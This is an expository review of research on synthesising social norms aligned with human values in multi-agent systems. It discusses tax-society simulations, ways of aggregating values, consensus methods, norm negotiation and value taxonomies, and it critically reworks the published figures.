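Checking whether a given change achieves a goal is fairly quick, because the time needed grows only as a polynomial in the size of the model and the formula. Finding a suitable change of limited size is NP-complete, which means a proposed solution is easy to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Galimullin and Kuijer (2024) obtained the same result in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* for laws that permit an action only when some ATL formula is true. The problem is also NP-complete when the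 designer must learn a norm solely from labelled records of past behaviour, according to *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021).

The size of the model is a more immediate obstacle for the tax society. Wealth can take any value, so there are infinitely many states. Even if a state recorded only which group each agent was in, there would be more than 10¹³⁵ of them. A proof has to cover all the states or treat large numbers of them as equivalent, whereas a simulation needs to visit only a tiny fraction. The guarantee also holds only for the model, so the robots may still end up on the balcony if their wheels slip and the model doesn't include slipping.

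A basic ATL goal is either achieved or not, but a designer can still measure degrees of success by giving each goal a weight and adding up the weights of those achieved. Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, do this and also count the agents' losses from the restrictions. Suppose preventing exploitation in one round of the prisoner's dilemma is worth 10 points to the platform, and α and β each lose 3 points by giving up defection. The platform could compensate both and still be 4 points better off.

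But only the agents know their own costs, and α might claim 5, hoping for a larger payment. Wu and colleagues design an auction in which each agent does best, on average, by reporting its true cost, and no agent expects to lose by taking part. Among all auctions with these two properties, theirs gives the platform the highest expected profit. Choosing the restrictions is still computationally hard, so they express the problem as an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem for which powerful software exists.

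## What if there are several values, or people disagree?

The function Prf handles one agent and one value at a time, but a platform has many users, and most of them care about more than one thing. Pursuing a single value can also go badly wrong, as when the tax norms that best served equality made most of the evaders rich. Sierra and colleagues therefore use aggregation functions, which combine several scores into one. They point out that their consequentialism doesn't determine which function to use.

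### Values first or people first?

A group can reach a single score in two ways. Each person can combine their own scores for the different values into an overall preference, and the group can then combine those preferences. Or the group can first combine everyone's scores for each value, then combine the results across values.

Suppose two families on uHelp, α and β, consider sending two adults to every school pick-up instead of one. α thinks this would make the children much safer but do nothing for friendship between the families. β thinks it would add no safety but would let the families get to know each other.

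| | Safety | Friendship |
|---|---|---|
| **α** | 1 | 0 |
| **β** | 0 | 1 |

If every step is a plain average, both routes give 0.5, and Sierra and colleagues show that the two routes always agree when every step is a plain average. But suppose the families judge a change by its effect on the value it serves least. They then combine values by taking the minimum, while still averaging over people. If they combine values first, α and β each score 0, so the group's score is 0. If they combine people first, safety and friendship each average 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5.

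The better route depends on why the families disagree. If they disagree about the facts, such as whether a second adult prevents accidents, it makes sense to pool their estimates for each value before combining the values. If they mean different things by "safety" and "friendship", pooling this way hides that neither family thinks the change serves both values.

The order of averaging can also matter when people weigh the values differently. Suppose family α gives safety a weight of 0.8 and friendship 0.2, and family β does the opposite. Each family scores 1 on the value it cares about most and 0 on the other. Combining values first gives each family 0.8, so the group scores 0.8. Combining families first gives each value 0.5, so the group scores 0.5 however the values are weighted. This second method loses the information that each family gets what it cares about most. Sierra and colleagues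 recognise that people may combine values by different methods, and that the order then matters.

### Two values in the tax society

Montes and Sierra avoid the question of order in their 2022 model because the designer gives each value one meaning for everybody. They still had to combine values when they searched for tax norms that serve both equality and fairness, which they define as evaders ending up in the poorest group. They required both values to score well at once, which they call a demanding position, so they multiplied the two scores. In a separate search, they looked for norms that maximize the lower of the two scores.

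| Norms chosen to maximise | Equality | Fairness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing (the baseline)** | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| **Equality** | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| **Fairness** | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| **Product of the two scores** | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| **Lower of the two scores** | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The conflict between equality and fairness is uneven. The norms for equality have a fairness score of −0.28, meaning that only 36 per cent of the evaders are in the poorest group. The norms for fairness raise equality from 0.34 to 0.60, although the fairness formula does not measure inequality. Montes and Sierra describe this as a collateral effect of moving so much money around.

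Under the norms for the product, 94 per cent of the evaders end up in the poorest group, yet the society is still more equal than under the norms for fairness. Montes and Sierra suggest that the norms for the product rely more on fines, which hurt only evaders. The surcharge is higher, at 77 per cent instead of 56, but an evader has only a 31 per cent chance of being caught at each step, so evaders pay less on average than under the norms for fairness.

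The amount an evader loses when caught seems to be the important factor, as it was under the norms for fairness. The tax rates in the upper four groups run from 56 to 79 per cent, so with the surcharge, a caught evader in any of those groups owes at least 99 per cent of its wealth. Nearly 98 per cent of evaders can expect to be caught at least once in ten steps. Honest agents in the upper groups pay the same high taxes but get much of the money back. By the group averages used earlier, they end a step with 50 to 80 each, compared with 44 to 92 under the norms for fairness.

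### The trouble with multiplying scores

Multiplying the scores gives sensible results when both are positive. Two negative scores would give a positive product, so Montes and Sierra put a minus sign in front of it. They do not discuss the problem that arises when one score is negative and the other is positive.

Suppose equality scores −0.2 and fairness rises from −0.1 to 0.5. The combined score falls from −0.02 to −0.10, even though neither value's score got worse. With equality fixed at −0.2, the combined score is highest when fairness is exactly 0, and perfect fairness gives −0.2, the same as complete unfairness.

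This happens in the tax society too. Compared with the baseline, the norms for equality raise equality from 0.34 to 0.95 and fairness from −0.59 to −0.28, but the combined score drops from −0.22 to −0.26.

A combination rule should summarise how well a state does by the designer's chosen values. If one state is better than another by one of those values and no worse by the rest, the designer has no reason to prefer the second state. A rule that ranks the second state higher penalises something the designer has declared good, and a search that follows the rule will avoid it. For example, when fairness is below 0, this search favours candidates that are closer to neutral on equality over candidates that are more equal.

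The flaw probably had little effect on the norms the search chose, since they score well above 0 on both values. But it may help explain why tax collection had a Shapley value of zero in this system. When collection comes before enforcement, it makes honest agents more equal while evaders stay rich, so the gain in equality lowers the product.

A simple fix is to rescale each score to between 0 and 1, by adding 1 and halving, before multiplying. The first example then rises from 0.18 to 0.30. With the averages in the table, the new rule gives 0.14 for the baseline, 0.35 for the norms for equality and 0.80 for the norms chosen by the original product, which are still the best of the five.

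### How compatible are two values?

Montes and Sierra also define a set of values as compatible to degree d under a normative system N if N's degree of alignment with each value is at least d. The highest such d is the lowest of these alignment scores. Equality and fairness are therefore compatible to degree −0.28 under the norms for equality, 0.60 under the norms for fairness and 0.71 under the norms for the product. This means two values that conflict under one tax code may be compatible under another.

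The compatibility maximising normative system is the one with the highest degree:

N‡ = arg max min Algn(N, v)

where the minimum is over the values v and the maximum over the normative systems N. In the tax society it reaches 0.74. Montes and Sierra remark that both values end up with the same score although nothing in the search required it, but this is what one would expect. As long as the designer can give up some of the higher score to raise the lower one, the search will keep doing so until they meet.

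Compared with the norms for the product, this system gains 0.03 in equality but loses 0.14 in fairness, which may be too much. It also splits the society into two clusters, one with less than 50 each and one with more, and all the evaders are in the first. Montes and Sierra concede that the system is arguably not much of an improvement.

They compare the system to a Pareto optimal outcome, since no other system in the family can do better on every value at once. But another system could still do better on one value without doing worse on the others. For example, a system that scored 0.74 on equality and 0.90 on fairness would have the same minimum, so the rule would rank the two equally. A designer could break the tie by comparing the second-lowest scores.

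The order of calculation matters here too, with simulated paths in place of families. Suppose half of the paths end with perfect equality (1) and neutral fairness (0), and the other half with the reverse. Each value averages 0.5, so the values are compatible to degree 0.5, even though every path ends with a 0 on one of them. Montes and Sierra point out that taking the minimum in each final state and then averaging, which gives 0 here, is a different optimisation problem. That version suits a designer who needs every outcome to be acceptable, because the society will live through only one path.

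### Searching for a range of options

Any combination rule fixes how much of one value to give up for another before the designer has seen which trade-offs are possible. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, postpone that choice by treating each value as a separate objective. They search for a Pareto front, a set of normative systems in which none can be improved on one value without doing worse on another.

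In one version of the tax society, the government wants equality, but the groups it taxes want other things. The poorest group wants a low tax rate for itself, the second poorest holds no value, the middle group wants fairness, the fourth wants to gain as much as possible from the common fund, and the richest wants a larger share of all wealth.

Riad and colleagues ran four evolutionary algorithms 30 times each and compared their fronts by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a front covers. With only equality and fairness, NSGA-II had the highest average, 0.90, statistically tied with two others, while the fourth, MOMBI2, averaged 0.03. With all five values, MOMBI2 was statistically tied for the best result. Designers therefore cannot assume that an algorithm tested on two values will perform similarly on five.

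Someone still has to choose an option from the front, and Riad and colleagues let the citizens vote. Each citizen picks one of the norms at random and votes for the option with the highest figure for that norm, using its own group's figure for taxes and payouts. The values assigned to the groups don't affect how citizens vote. Taken literally, this rule means that a poor citizen who picks taxation votes for the highest tax on the poor. The option that won the five-value vote taxes the poorest group at 71 per cent, more than any other group, and so scores only 0.29 out of 1 on the value that group was given.

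In the two-value search, one option they report scores 0.86 on equality and 0.80 on fairness, which would beat the 0.74 that Montes and Sierra reached on both. But the norms printed beside these scores break the model's limits. They set the share of evaders caught at 92 per cent, when the maximum is 50, and the shares of the common fund add up to 276 per cent instead of 100. Perhaps the program rescaled the figures before using them, but the paper does not say so.

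The paper's claim to have achieved better results than Montes and Sierra is also hard to accept as it stands. The other option it reports scores 0.93 on equality and 0 on fairness. In the same table, Montes and Sierra's norms for equality have 0.95 and 0, so they are better on one value and equal on the other. (Montes and Sierra themselves give −0.28 for the fairness of those norms.)

### Merging value systems

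The methods so far combine scores for states or norms, but we could instead merge the value systems behind the scores. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a person's value system with two sets of numbers: a weight for each value, and a judgement of how well each available option serves each value. Two people can give safety the same weight and still disagree about whether a private car is safe.

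*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) and *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) use regression to find a single consensus. The consensus is the value system closest to everyone's, with a number p determining how closeness is measured. Suppose five families give safety weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The table shows the consensus for three settings of p.

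| p | What the consensus minimises | Consensus | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | The sum of the distances | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| **2** | The sum of the squared distances | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **∞** | The largest distance | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.35 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first setting utilitarian and the last egalitarian. The utilitarian consensus is the median, which would stay the same if the last family raised its weight to 1. The egalitarian consensus would move to 0.60 because it depends only on the two extreme families. The egalitarian setting protects people with unusual views but also rewards exaggeration.

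They tried the method on a public consultation about energy policy and on the European Values Study, a large survey. The consensus depended on the ethical principle chosen, so the designer still has to choose one, though the regression makes that choice explicit.

A single consensus may also represent nobody. If half of the families gave safety a weight of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the average of 0.5 would be far from all of them. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues therefore let people form several groups, each with its own agreement. Every agent starts from its own value system and states how far it is willing to move. At each step it moves towards the agents it is linked to, but also partly back towards its original value system. Two agents stay linked only while the distance between their value systems is below the smaller of their limits. Agents that remain connected converge on a shared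 value system.

People in a group resist changes more on the values they care about. In the paper's example, four friends rate the safety of travelling by private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 7. The second friend gives safety a weight of 0.6, and the third gives it 0.3. The penalty for moving their rating by one point is (1/0.4)² = 6.25 for the second friend and (1/0.7)² = 2.04 for the third. If all four had to agree, the formula would give about 3.1 instead of the plain average of 3.5, mainly because of the second friend.

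The procedure does not guarantee that each member finds the group's agreement acceptable, although the limits are meant to ensure this, because it compares the agents' current positions with each other and not with where they started. Suppose four people with equal weights rate an option at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each will move by at most 1.2. Neighbouring ratings are only 1 apart, close enough to link, so with small steps all four converge on 2.5. The first and last people have then each moved by 1.5, more than they agreed to.

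The first test used data from 876 people who took part in the energy consultation that the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân held in 2020. They had judged six policies, and earlier researchers had estimated their value systems from the answers. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues set the limits themselves and used the same ones for everyone. The tightest limits produced 45 groups, one large and many tiny, often with a single member. Looser limits produced 8, 3 and finally 1. Hernández-Sánchez's team preferred the division into eight, where one group gave first place to becoming the sustainable energy provider for the whole country and another ranked it last.

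The method divided 36 countries in the European Values Study into 11, 2 or 1 groups. With two groups, one contained mainly Eastern European countries, together with Italy and Portugal, and the other contained mostly Western European ones. The first group leaned towards religiosity and the second towards permissiveness. According to the paper, the religious group viewed divorce and adoption by same-sex couples more favourably than the permissive group did. This is odd, so two labels may have been swapped.

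In both studies, participants were generally closer to their group's agreement than to the single consensus produced by regression. The egalitarian consensus kept the Dutch participants' scores for the judgements in a narrow range, from about −12 to −8, where 0 is a perfect match, but most people scored higher with several groups. Some of this improvement is automatic, since smaller groups of similar people are easier to satisfy, and a group of one would always score 0. It is harder to decide what to do with eight agreements. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas. On uHelp, circles of families could have their own pick-up rules, but the whole tax society has to share one tax code.

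### Negotiating the norms themselves

People who cannot agree on values may still agree on a norm. *Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) presents a software agent that negotiates over norms. Its main example is a dispute about medical records between a hospital, which puts patient privacy above national security, and a government agency, which does the opposite.

Each offer is a set of norms, each specifying who owes what to whom and under what condition. A negotiator can change a norm's type, the people involved, the condition or the action. In a typical exchange, the agency asks for access to all records and the hospital responds by proposing a complete ban. The agency then asks for access only when a patient is involved in a national security case. The hospital accepts that condition but limits access to a single officer.

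The software agent scores each change by adding the weights of the values it promotes and subtracting the weights of those it demotes. If the hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and national security 0.3, limiting access to one officer scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An agency with the opposite weights would score the same change at −0.4. The two sides don't have to merge their values or reveal their weights. The agent starts with demanding offers and concedes more as the deadline approaches. When several offers are equally good for it, it picks the one most similar to its opponent's last offer.

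Sixteen computer science students played the government agency against this agent and against a simpler one that conceded one step at a time. Seven had to seek unrestricted access, and nine had instructions that left more room for compromise. Aydoğan and colleagues measured social welfare as the average of the two sides' scores for the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Nova | Simpler agent | p-value |
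|---|---|---|---|
| **Unrestricted access** | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| **Room for compromise** | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Neither difference is significant at the usual 95 per cent level, which is unsurprising with so few participants. But the students with room for compromise rated their agreements with Nova significantly higher, at 7.8 out of 10 compared with 4.6.

Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that Nova reaches better agreements, but judging by their figures, it seems mainly to reach agreement more often. Three students in each setting failed to agree with the simpler agent. If those failures counted as 0, the other students' agreements with it averaged about 0.49 and 0.50, almost the same as with Nova.

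Negotiation also gives no say to people who don't take part in it. The patients whose records are at stake have no negotiator of their own, so their privacy counts only as much as the hospital decides.

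## Should norms be judged only by their outcomes?

Nova, the negotiating agent, scores a change to a norm by the values that the change promotes and demotes, without predicting what anyone will do once the norm is in force. Marc Serramia, Maite Lopez-Sanchez, Juan Antonio Rodriguez-Aguilar and their co-authors choose whole sets of norms in a similar way. Someone states how each norm relates to each value, and a program picks the best consistent set from a list of candidates. By contrast, Montes and Sierra simulate a society and score the states it reaches.

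### Adding up support for values

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, write a norm as a permission, prohibition or obligation that applies to a role and an action, such as an obligation on all airline passengers to register their passports. Every norm has a support rate for every value, from −1 if it totally demotes the value to 1 if it totally promotes it. The society also has an order of preference over the values. The method turns this order into numbers by giving each value the sum of the numbers of the values immediately below it, plus a random amount of up to 1. A norm's utility is then

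u(n) = Σᵥ support(n, v) × u(v)

and the utility of a set of norms is the sum of the utilities of its members.

A set of norms is acceptable, or sound, only if no two of its norms conflict and none is redundant, so it can't include two interchangeable norms, or a general norm together with a special case of it. Finding the best sound set is NP-hard, but standard optimisation software can solve large cases quickly. In the hardest tests without values, it needed about 7 seconds for 1,000 norms and under five minutes for 5,000. Adding values made little difference. Serramia and colleagues had in mind sites like Parlement et Citoyens, where the French public had proposed 1,411 articles of law by November 2017, too many for anyone to simulate a society under every combination of them.

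### Using only a ranking of values

Support rates are hard to justify. Few people could say whether a passport check promotes safety to degree 0.6 or 0.7. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, therefore ask only which values each norm promotes and how the values rank. Their example has seven candidate norms for an airport border:

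| Norm | Value it promotes |
|---|---|
| **Open border:** everyone may cross freely | Free movement |
| **ID:** everyone must show an identity document | Safety |
| **Passport:** everyone must show a passport | Safety |
| **Security:** everyone must pass a security check | Safety |
| **Form for all:** everyone must fill in a customs form | Safety |
| **Form for foreigners:** only foreign travellers must fill it in | Safety |
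| **Form for locals:** only local travellers must fill it in | Safety |

The open-border norm conflicts with all the other norms. ID and passport are interchangeable, and requiring the form for everyone makes the two narrower form requirements redundant.

Suppose the society ranks free movement above safety. The set of norms that promote a value gets that value's rank, so the set containing only the open border ranks above the set of six safety norms. Each norm's rank then depends on the sets it appears in, which puts the open border first and the other six tied for second. The method compares sets of norms by how many first-ranked norms they contain, and uses second-ranked norms only to break ties. The open border alone has counts of (1, 0), while passport, security and the form for all together have counts of (0, 3). The open border wins because it has more first-ranked norms.

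The software does not have to list all 128 sets that seven norms can form. It gives each of the six safety norms a weight of 1 and the open border a weight of 7, so that the open border outweighs the safety norms combined. It then finds the sound set with the greatest total weight.

Serramia and colleagues contrast this result with that of their 2018 method. If safety has a utility of 1 and free movement 2, the three checks score 3 and the open border 2, so a society that prefers free movement gets the checks. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar describe this as a general weakness of adding up utilities, because several "mediocre" norms that serve lesser values can outweigh one that serves the most important value.

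But the airport comparison leaves out demotion, which the 2018 method counts. If each check totally demotes free movement and the open border totally demotes safety, a check scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the open border scores 2 − 1 = 1. Both methods then choose the open border. Mediocre norms that are neutral towards the most important value can still displace a better norm, but only if they conflict with that norm or compete with it for a limited budget.

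Relying on a ranking has the opposite fault. One norm that serves the top value outweighs any number of norms that serve the next one, even if the society only slightly prefers free movement to safety. With 1,000 safety norms on the list, the open border would have a weight of 1,001.

The method also misses differences that travellers would notice. When safety ranks first, Serramia and colleagues name two winning sets, which combine the security check and the form for all with either ID or passport. But six sets tie under their own constraints. Replacing the form for all with the form for foreigners still leaves three safety norms, so making only foreigners fill in a form ranks as highly as making everyone do it. A designer who objects to this would have to add equal treatment to the values.

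If the two values rank equally, only the number of norms counts, so the three norms requiring checks win over the one that opens the border. But if the checks were written as a single norm, "everyone must go through border control", the two sides would tie. The result depends on how many norms the same rules are split into.

### From judgements about actions to norms

Both versions take the links between norms and values as given. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* derives them from judgements about the actions that the norms regulate. For each value, one function, do(a), measures how praiseworthy it is to perform action a, and another, skip(a), how praiseworthy it is not to. Both range from −1 (blameworthy) to 1, and they cannot both be positive or both be negative. The degree to which a norm promotes the value depends on its type:

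- **Obligation:** (do(a) − skip(a)) / 2
- **Permission:** ε × (do(a) − skip(a)) / 2
- **Prohibition:** (skip(a) − do(a)) / 2

The designer chooses ε, between 0 and 1, to set how much a permission counts compared with an obligation.

In the paper's example, agents walk between two points and find garbage in their way, which they can kick aside or carry to a bin. Of the two values in the example, civility ranks above timeliness, so civility has a weight of 2 and timeliness a weight of 1. Carrying away garbage that blocks the path scores 0.8 for civility, and leaving it scores 0, so an obligation to carry it away promotes civility to degree 0.4. The table gives the other results, with ε = 1.

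| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must clean up garbage in the way** | 0.4 | −0.5 | 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| **Must clean up all garbage in sight** | 0.5 | −1 | 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| **May kick garbage aside** | −1 | 1 | 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1 |

No two of these norms can be in force together, so the method selects only the obligation to clean up garbage that is in the way. A ban on kicking garbage would score 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 by the same formulas, and it could be in force alongside that obligation. The method doesn't find this ban because, like Montes and Sierra's search, it considers only norms that the designer has supplied.

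The paper also takes judgements from the European Values Study on two actions, adoption by same-sex couples and divorce when justified, and considers two values, religion and permissiveness. It uses religious respondents' answers as the judgements for religion and other respondents' answers as the judgements for permissiveness. The method recommends permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania, where each group judged both actions negatively on average. It bases these recommendations only on approval and disapproval, and does not predict how a ban on divorce would affect the people living under it.

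### What a label cannot tell

Montes and Sierra object to the whole approach because its users assert that a norm promotes a value without showing what the norm brings about. For example, whether the 4-point fine in the prisoner's dilemma promotes personal gain depends on how the agents choose their actions, so no single label is correct.

Norms can also depend on each other. In the tax society, collecting taxes helped fairness only when combined with enforcement. The selection methods treat some norms as incompatible or redundant but otherwise evaluate each norm separately, so they cannot represent a fine that works only alongside detection. A designer could combine collection, detection and the fine into one candidate norm, but their combined effect would be hard to judge without a simulation.

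However, simulations also rest on assertions. Sierra and colleagues assume that agents act at random, and Montes and Sierra assume that evaders never stop evading. An airport may have no credible model of how smugglers respond to a customs form, while an experienced official may have a sound opinion about it. A designer could also combine the two kinds of evidence by simulating the norms that are easy to model and using the results as support rates.

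*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, by Serramia and colleagues, instead starts from a tradition in ethics that connects norms and values through the rightness of actions. On this view, an obligation promotes a value if the required action is good to perform and bad to skip. One can judge this before anyone acts. A score based on outcomes cannot reflect that judgement when right and wrong actions lead to the same outcome.

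### Two norms with the same result

Suppose α and β are families on uHelp, and software agents negotiate for them. β wants to borrow α's stroller. Under one norm, the agents may state only what they believe to be true. β's agent offers a blender in return, and α's agent accepts. Under another norm, the agents may bluff. β's agent offers the same blender and falsely claims that another family also wants the blender. α's agent accepts, as it would have anyway, and nobody discovers the lie. Either way, α ends up with the blender and β with the stroller.

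If the state records only who has what, both the 2022 formula and the 2019 average over transitions must give the two norms the same alignment with honesty, because the swap leads from the same starting state to the same final state under both norms.

If we judge actions, the two norms immediately get different scores. If making a false claim scores −1 for honesty and refraining scores 1, then with ε = 1 a norm that permits bluffing scores −1 and one that prohibits it scores 1.

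Someone who judges norms only by their outcomes could reply that families who discover a lie may later stop lending, and that a longer simulation would show this. The reply works for many lies, but it makes honesty matter only when a lie is discovered or changes what people do, and neither happens in the stroller case.

### Can the state record the lie?

A better reply is to add a count of false statements to the state. The two final states then differ, and a semantics function can give the one with the lie a lower score.

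The number of states depends on how much of the past the designer records. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the final totals depend only on how many times each agent has cooperated, from 0 to 10, so there are 11 × 11 = 121 possible pairs. If the state also counts how often each agent has cheated a cooperating partner, there are 286 possible final states. If it records every action in order, there are over a million.

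A well-chosen counter therefore requires little extra computation in a small game, but in a large group such as the tax society, recording whether each of the 200 agents has ever lied would multiply the number of possible states by up to 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Sampling can handle this, because the program only has to carry 200 extra yes-or-no entries along each path. Methods that prove guarantees would have to cover far more states.

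The designer would also have to specify whether a misleading silence counts as a lie, how the platform would detect false claims, and how much one lie reduces honesty. Recording lies in the state also conflicts with the assumption that the system has one explicit state, identical for every agent. If α's agent could read that state, it would see the lie and no longer be deceived. The record would have to be hidden from the agents and used only for evaluation.

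Once the designer has decided how bad a lie is, the outcome model contains a judgement about an action, much like the function do(a). But the outcome model applies that judgement to every lie a norm leads to, while do(a) applies it only to the action the norm permits or requires. Suppose uHelp allows its moderators to pose as parents, and the ten lies they tell each month deter strangers from telling a hundred. The outcome model favours this norm because it reduces the total number of lies, whereas do(a) counts against it because it permits lying. The designer can make the outcome model count against the norm too by recording only the moderators' lies, but must first decide whose lies matter.

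The approach of Serramia and colleagues treats honesty as a value that others can outweigh, not as an absolute duty. If safety has a weight of 2 and honesty a weight of 1, a permission to lie that fully promotes safety and fully demotes honesty scores 2 − 1 = 1 and can be chosen. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* acknowledges that its method is inherently utilitarian and notes the usual objections, including the difficulty of measuring how good a norm is. *Value-aligned AI* adds that the quantitative method is not strictly consequentialist, because its utilities come from support for values and not from the consequences of actions.

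Both works assume that every candidate norm is acceptable by itself, so whoever draws up the list has to apply any absolute prohibitions before the calculation begins. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong, for example, has to leave permissions to lie off the list. An outcome model can include this prohibition in the same way, by excluding those permissions from the family of norms it searches.

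### Are values preferences at all?

Both sides in this dispute assume that values can be turned into an ordering or a number. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenge this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They mainly criticise AI systems that learn a reward function from people's choices and then maximise it. According to a research brief from the Technical University of Munich (IEAI, 2026), most AI systems deployed at scale rest on the assumption that behaviour that matches people's preferences also matches their values.

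One of their objections is that preferences can be incomplete. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. If the person did regard them as exactly equal, adding €100 to the first option would make them prefer it, but someone who cannot compare the two might still prefer neither. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

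A semantics function cannot treat two options as incomparable. If the two options have the same score and the extra €100 raises the first one's score, the first must rank above the second. The 2019 function Prf could return 0 both before and after the improvement, since its definition does not require consistency between pairs. But then 0 could mean either "equally good" or "not comparable", with no way to tell which.

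Some decision theorists reply that a rational agent must be able to compare everything, or others could exploit it. Suppose an agent can stay (A), move (B), or stay with €100 less (A−). If it cannot compare B with either version of staying, it might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up €100 worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on a counter-argument by Thornley and Petersen that the agent can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it would refuse A−. To follow this rule, the agent must remember its earlier choices, but it doesn't have to rank A against B.

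Gaps often arise because the values have no common scale. Nobody has a rule for trading off political freedom against protection from poverty that applies in every situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as the situation allows, and then decides, possibly with some comparisons unresolved.

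They also argue that preferences contain too little information. A preference shows which option a person favors but not why, so it is a poor guide to what the same person would want in a new situation. Reasons involve concepts such as helpfulness, and judging whether an act is helpful means working out what the other person was trying to do, which is more complicated than observing a feature of the result.

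They propose that AI systems follow normative standards suited to their social roles instead of preferences, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. A good assistant, for instance, would help the person make an informed choice and leave the decision to them, without pretending to know which country is better.

### Which objections apply to a model with norms?

Several of these objections do not apply to Montes and Sierra's work because it already uses norms. They do not infer values from people's choices, assume that people choose rationally, or give an AI system a utility function to maximise. They state what a value means, such as low inequality, and calculate the scores from that definition. Anyone can read the Gini formula and see why one state scores higher than another, although a formula based on wealth would be little help with a concept like helpfulness.

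The objection about a common scale does apply. When Montes and Sierra maximise the lower of two scores, they treat 0.74 for equality as equivalent to 0.74 for fairness, but no argument shows that these are equal amounts of anything. Riad and colleagues produce a range of options instead, which only postpones the comparison until someone has to choose one.

Serramia and colleagues' methods have the same difficulty. Their 2018 method allows values to be incomparable, but the random amounts it adds to the utilities determine which value counts for more. Their later methods require a complete ranking, which rules out incomparable values.

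How much this matters depends on the setting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score in narrow contexts such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another. Selling watches or sharing school runs is closer to these cases than designing a society's tax code is.

Their point about history applies to any model that scores single states. They note that a reward function cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise unless the state includes everything relevant from the past. The stroller example has the same problem, and adding the past to the state has the same drawbacks here. Ranking whole trajectories, as the 2026 work on learning value systems does, removes the need to store the past in each state.

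The largest disagreement is about what makes a norm acceptable. Montes and Sierra judge a norm by whether it leads to states that score well, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to agree to it. The honest agents who lost half their wealth under the tax code aimed at fairness would probably not have agreed to it, but their objection does not affect the score.

The Albanian recommendation faces a similar challenge because it relies on average opinion about what other people may do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that giving everyone's judgement equal weight can cause harm when most people are insensitive to discrimination. They suggest giving the people most directly affected priority, or in some cases a veto. Same-sex couples would then have much more influence on the adoption rule than their share of a national survey gives them.

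People still need predictions when they choose norms by agreement. Taxpayers negotiating a tax code need to know how it would affect them, and families discussing a pick-up rule need to know whether it would keep their children safe. Simulated outcomes can help answer these questions, even if the people affected make the final decision themselves instead of letting the score determine it.

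## Where do the preferences come from?

In the founding papers, the designer writes the formula that turns a value into a number. The people affected may later vote on or negotiate the norms, but the designer has already decided what counts as fair.

The definition of fairness can determine who gets help. Suppose a mother on uHelp asks for help five times and offers it eight times, but other families accept only two of her offers. If fairness means asking no more often than you offer, she is fair. If it means asking no more often than you help, she is unfair, and an app that enforces the rule will stop her from asking again. If it means that volunteers share the work equally, her requests don't matter.

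People who use the app disagree about what is fair. A community of single mothers wanted to discourage members who ask for help and never offer any. A community that supports older people rejected that idea, because the older members mostly ask. For that community, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

### Values as taxonomies

Osman and d’Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, use these two communities to develop a model that can hold several meanings of a value at once. Drawing on Schwartz and other social psychologists, they represent each value as a taxonomy

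V = (N, E, I)

where N is a set of nodes, E the arrows that lead from general concepts to more specific ones, and I a function that gives nodes their importance. "Fairness" is at the top. Below it are narrower concepts such as "balanced give and take" and "balanced division of labour". At the bottom are properties that a program can check, such as whether a member's requests are in proportion to their offers. A concept may have more than one parent, as "equal treatment" belongs under both equality and social justice.

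Only the properties connect the taxonomy to what happens on the platform. The uHelp taxonomy also includes "fair reward", but nobody has written a property for it, so it has no effect on any score yet.

Importance ranges from −1, for a concept the holder opposes, to 1. People rarely want to rate every node, so they rate some and a program fills in the rest, giving each parent the average importance of its children. Osman and d'Inverno would accept other kinds of average, as long as a parent's importance stays within the range of its children's.

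A community adapts the general taxonomy by changing the importance of its nodes. For example, the volunteers who support older people assign an importance of 0 to both versions of balanced give and take, and 0.9 to the equal division of work. Individuals can also have their own taxonomies, which restores the individual variation that the 2022 semantics function left out. To combine these individual taxonomies, Osman and d'Inverno suggest the regression method of Lera-Leri and colleagues.

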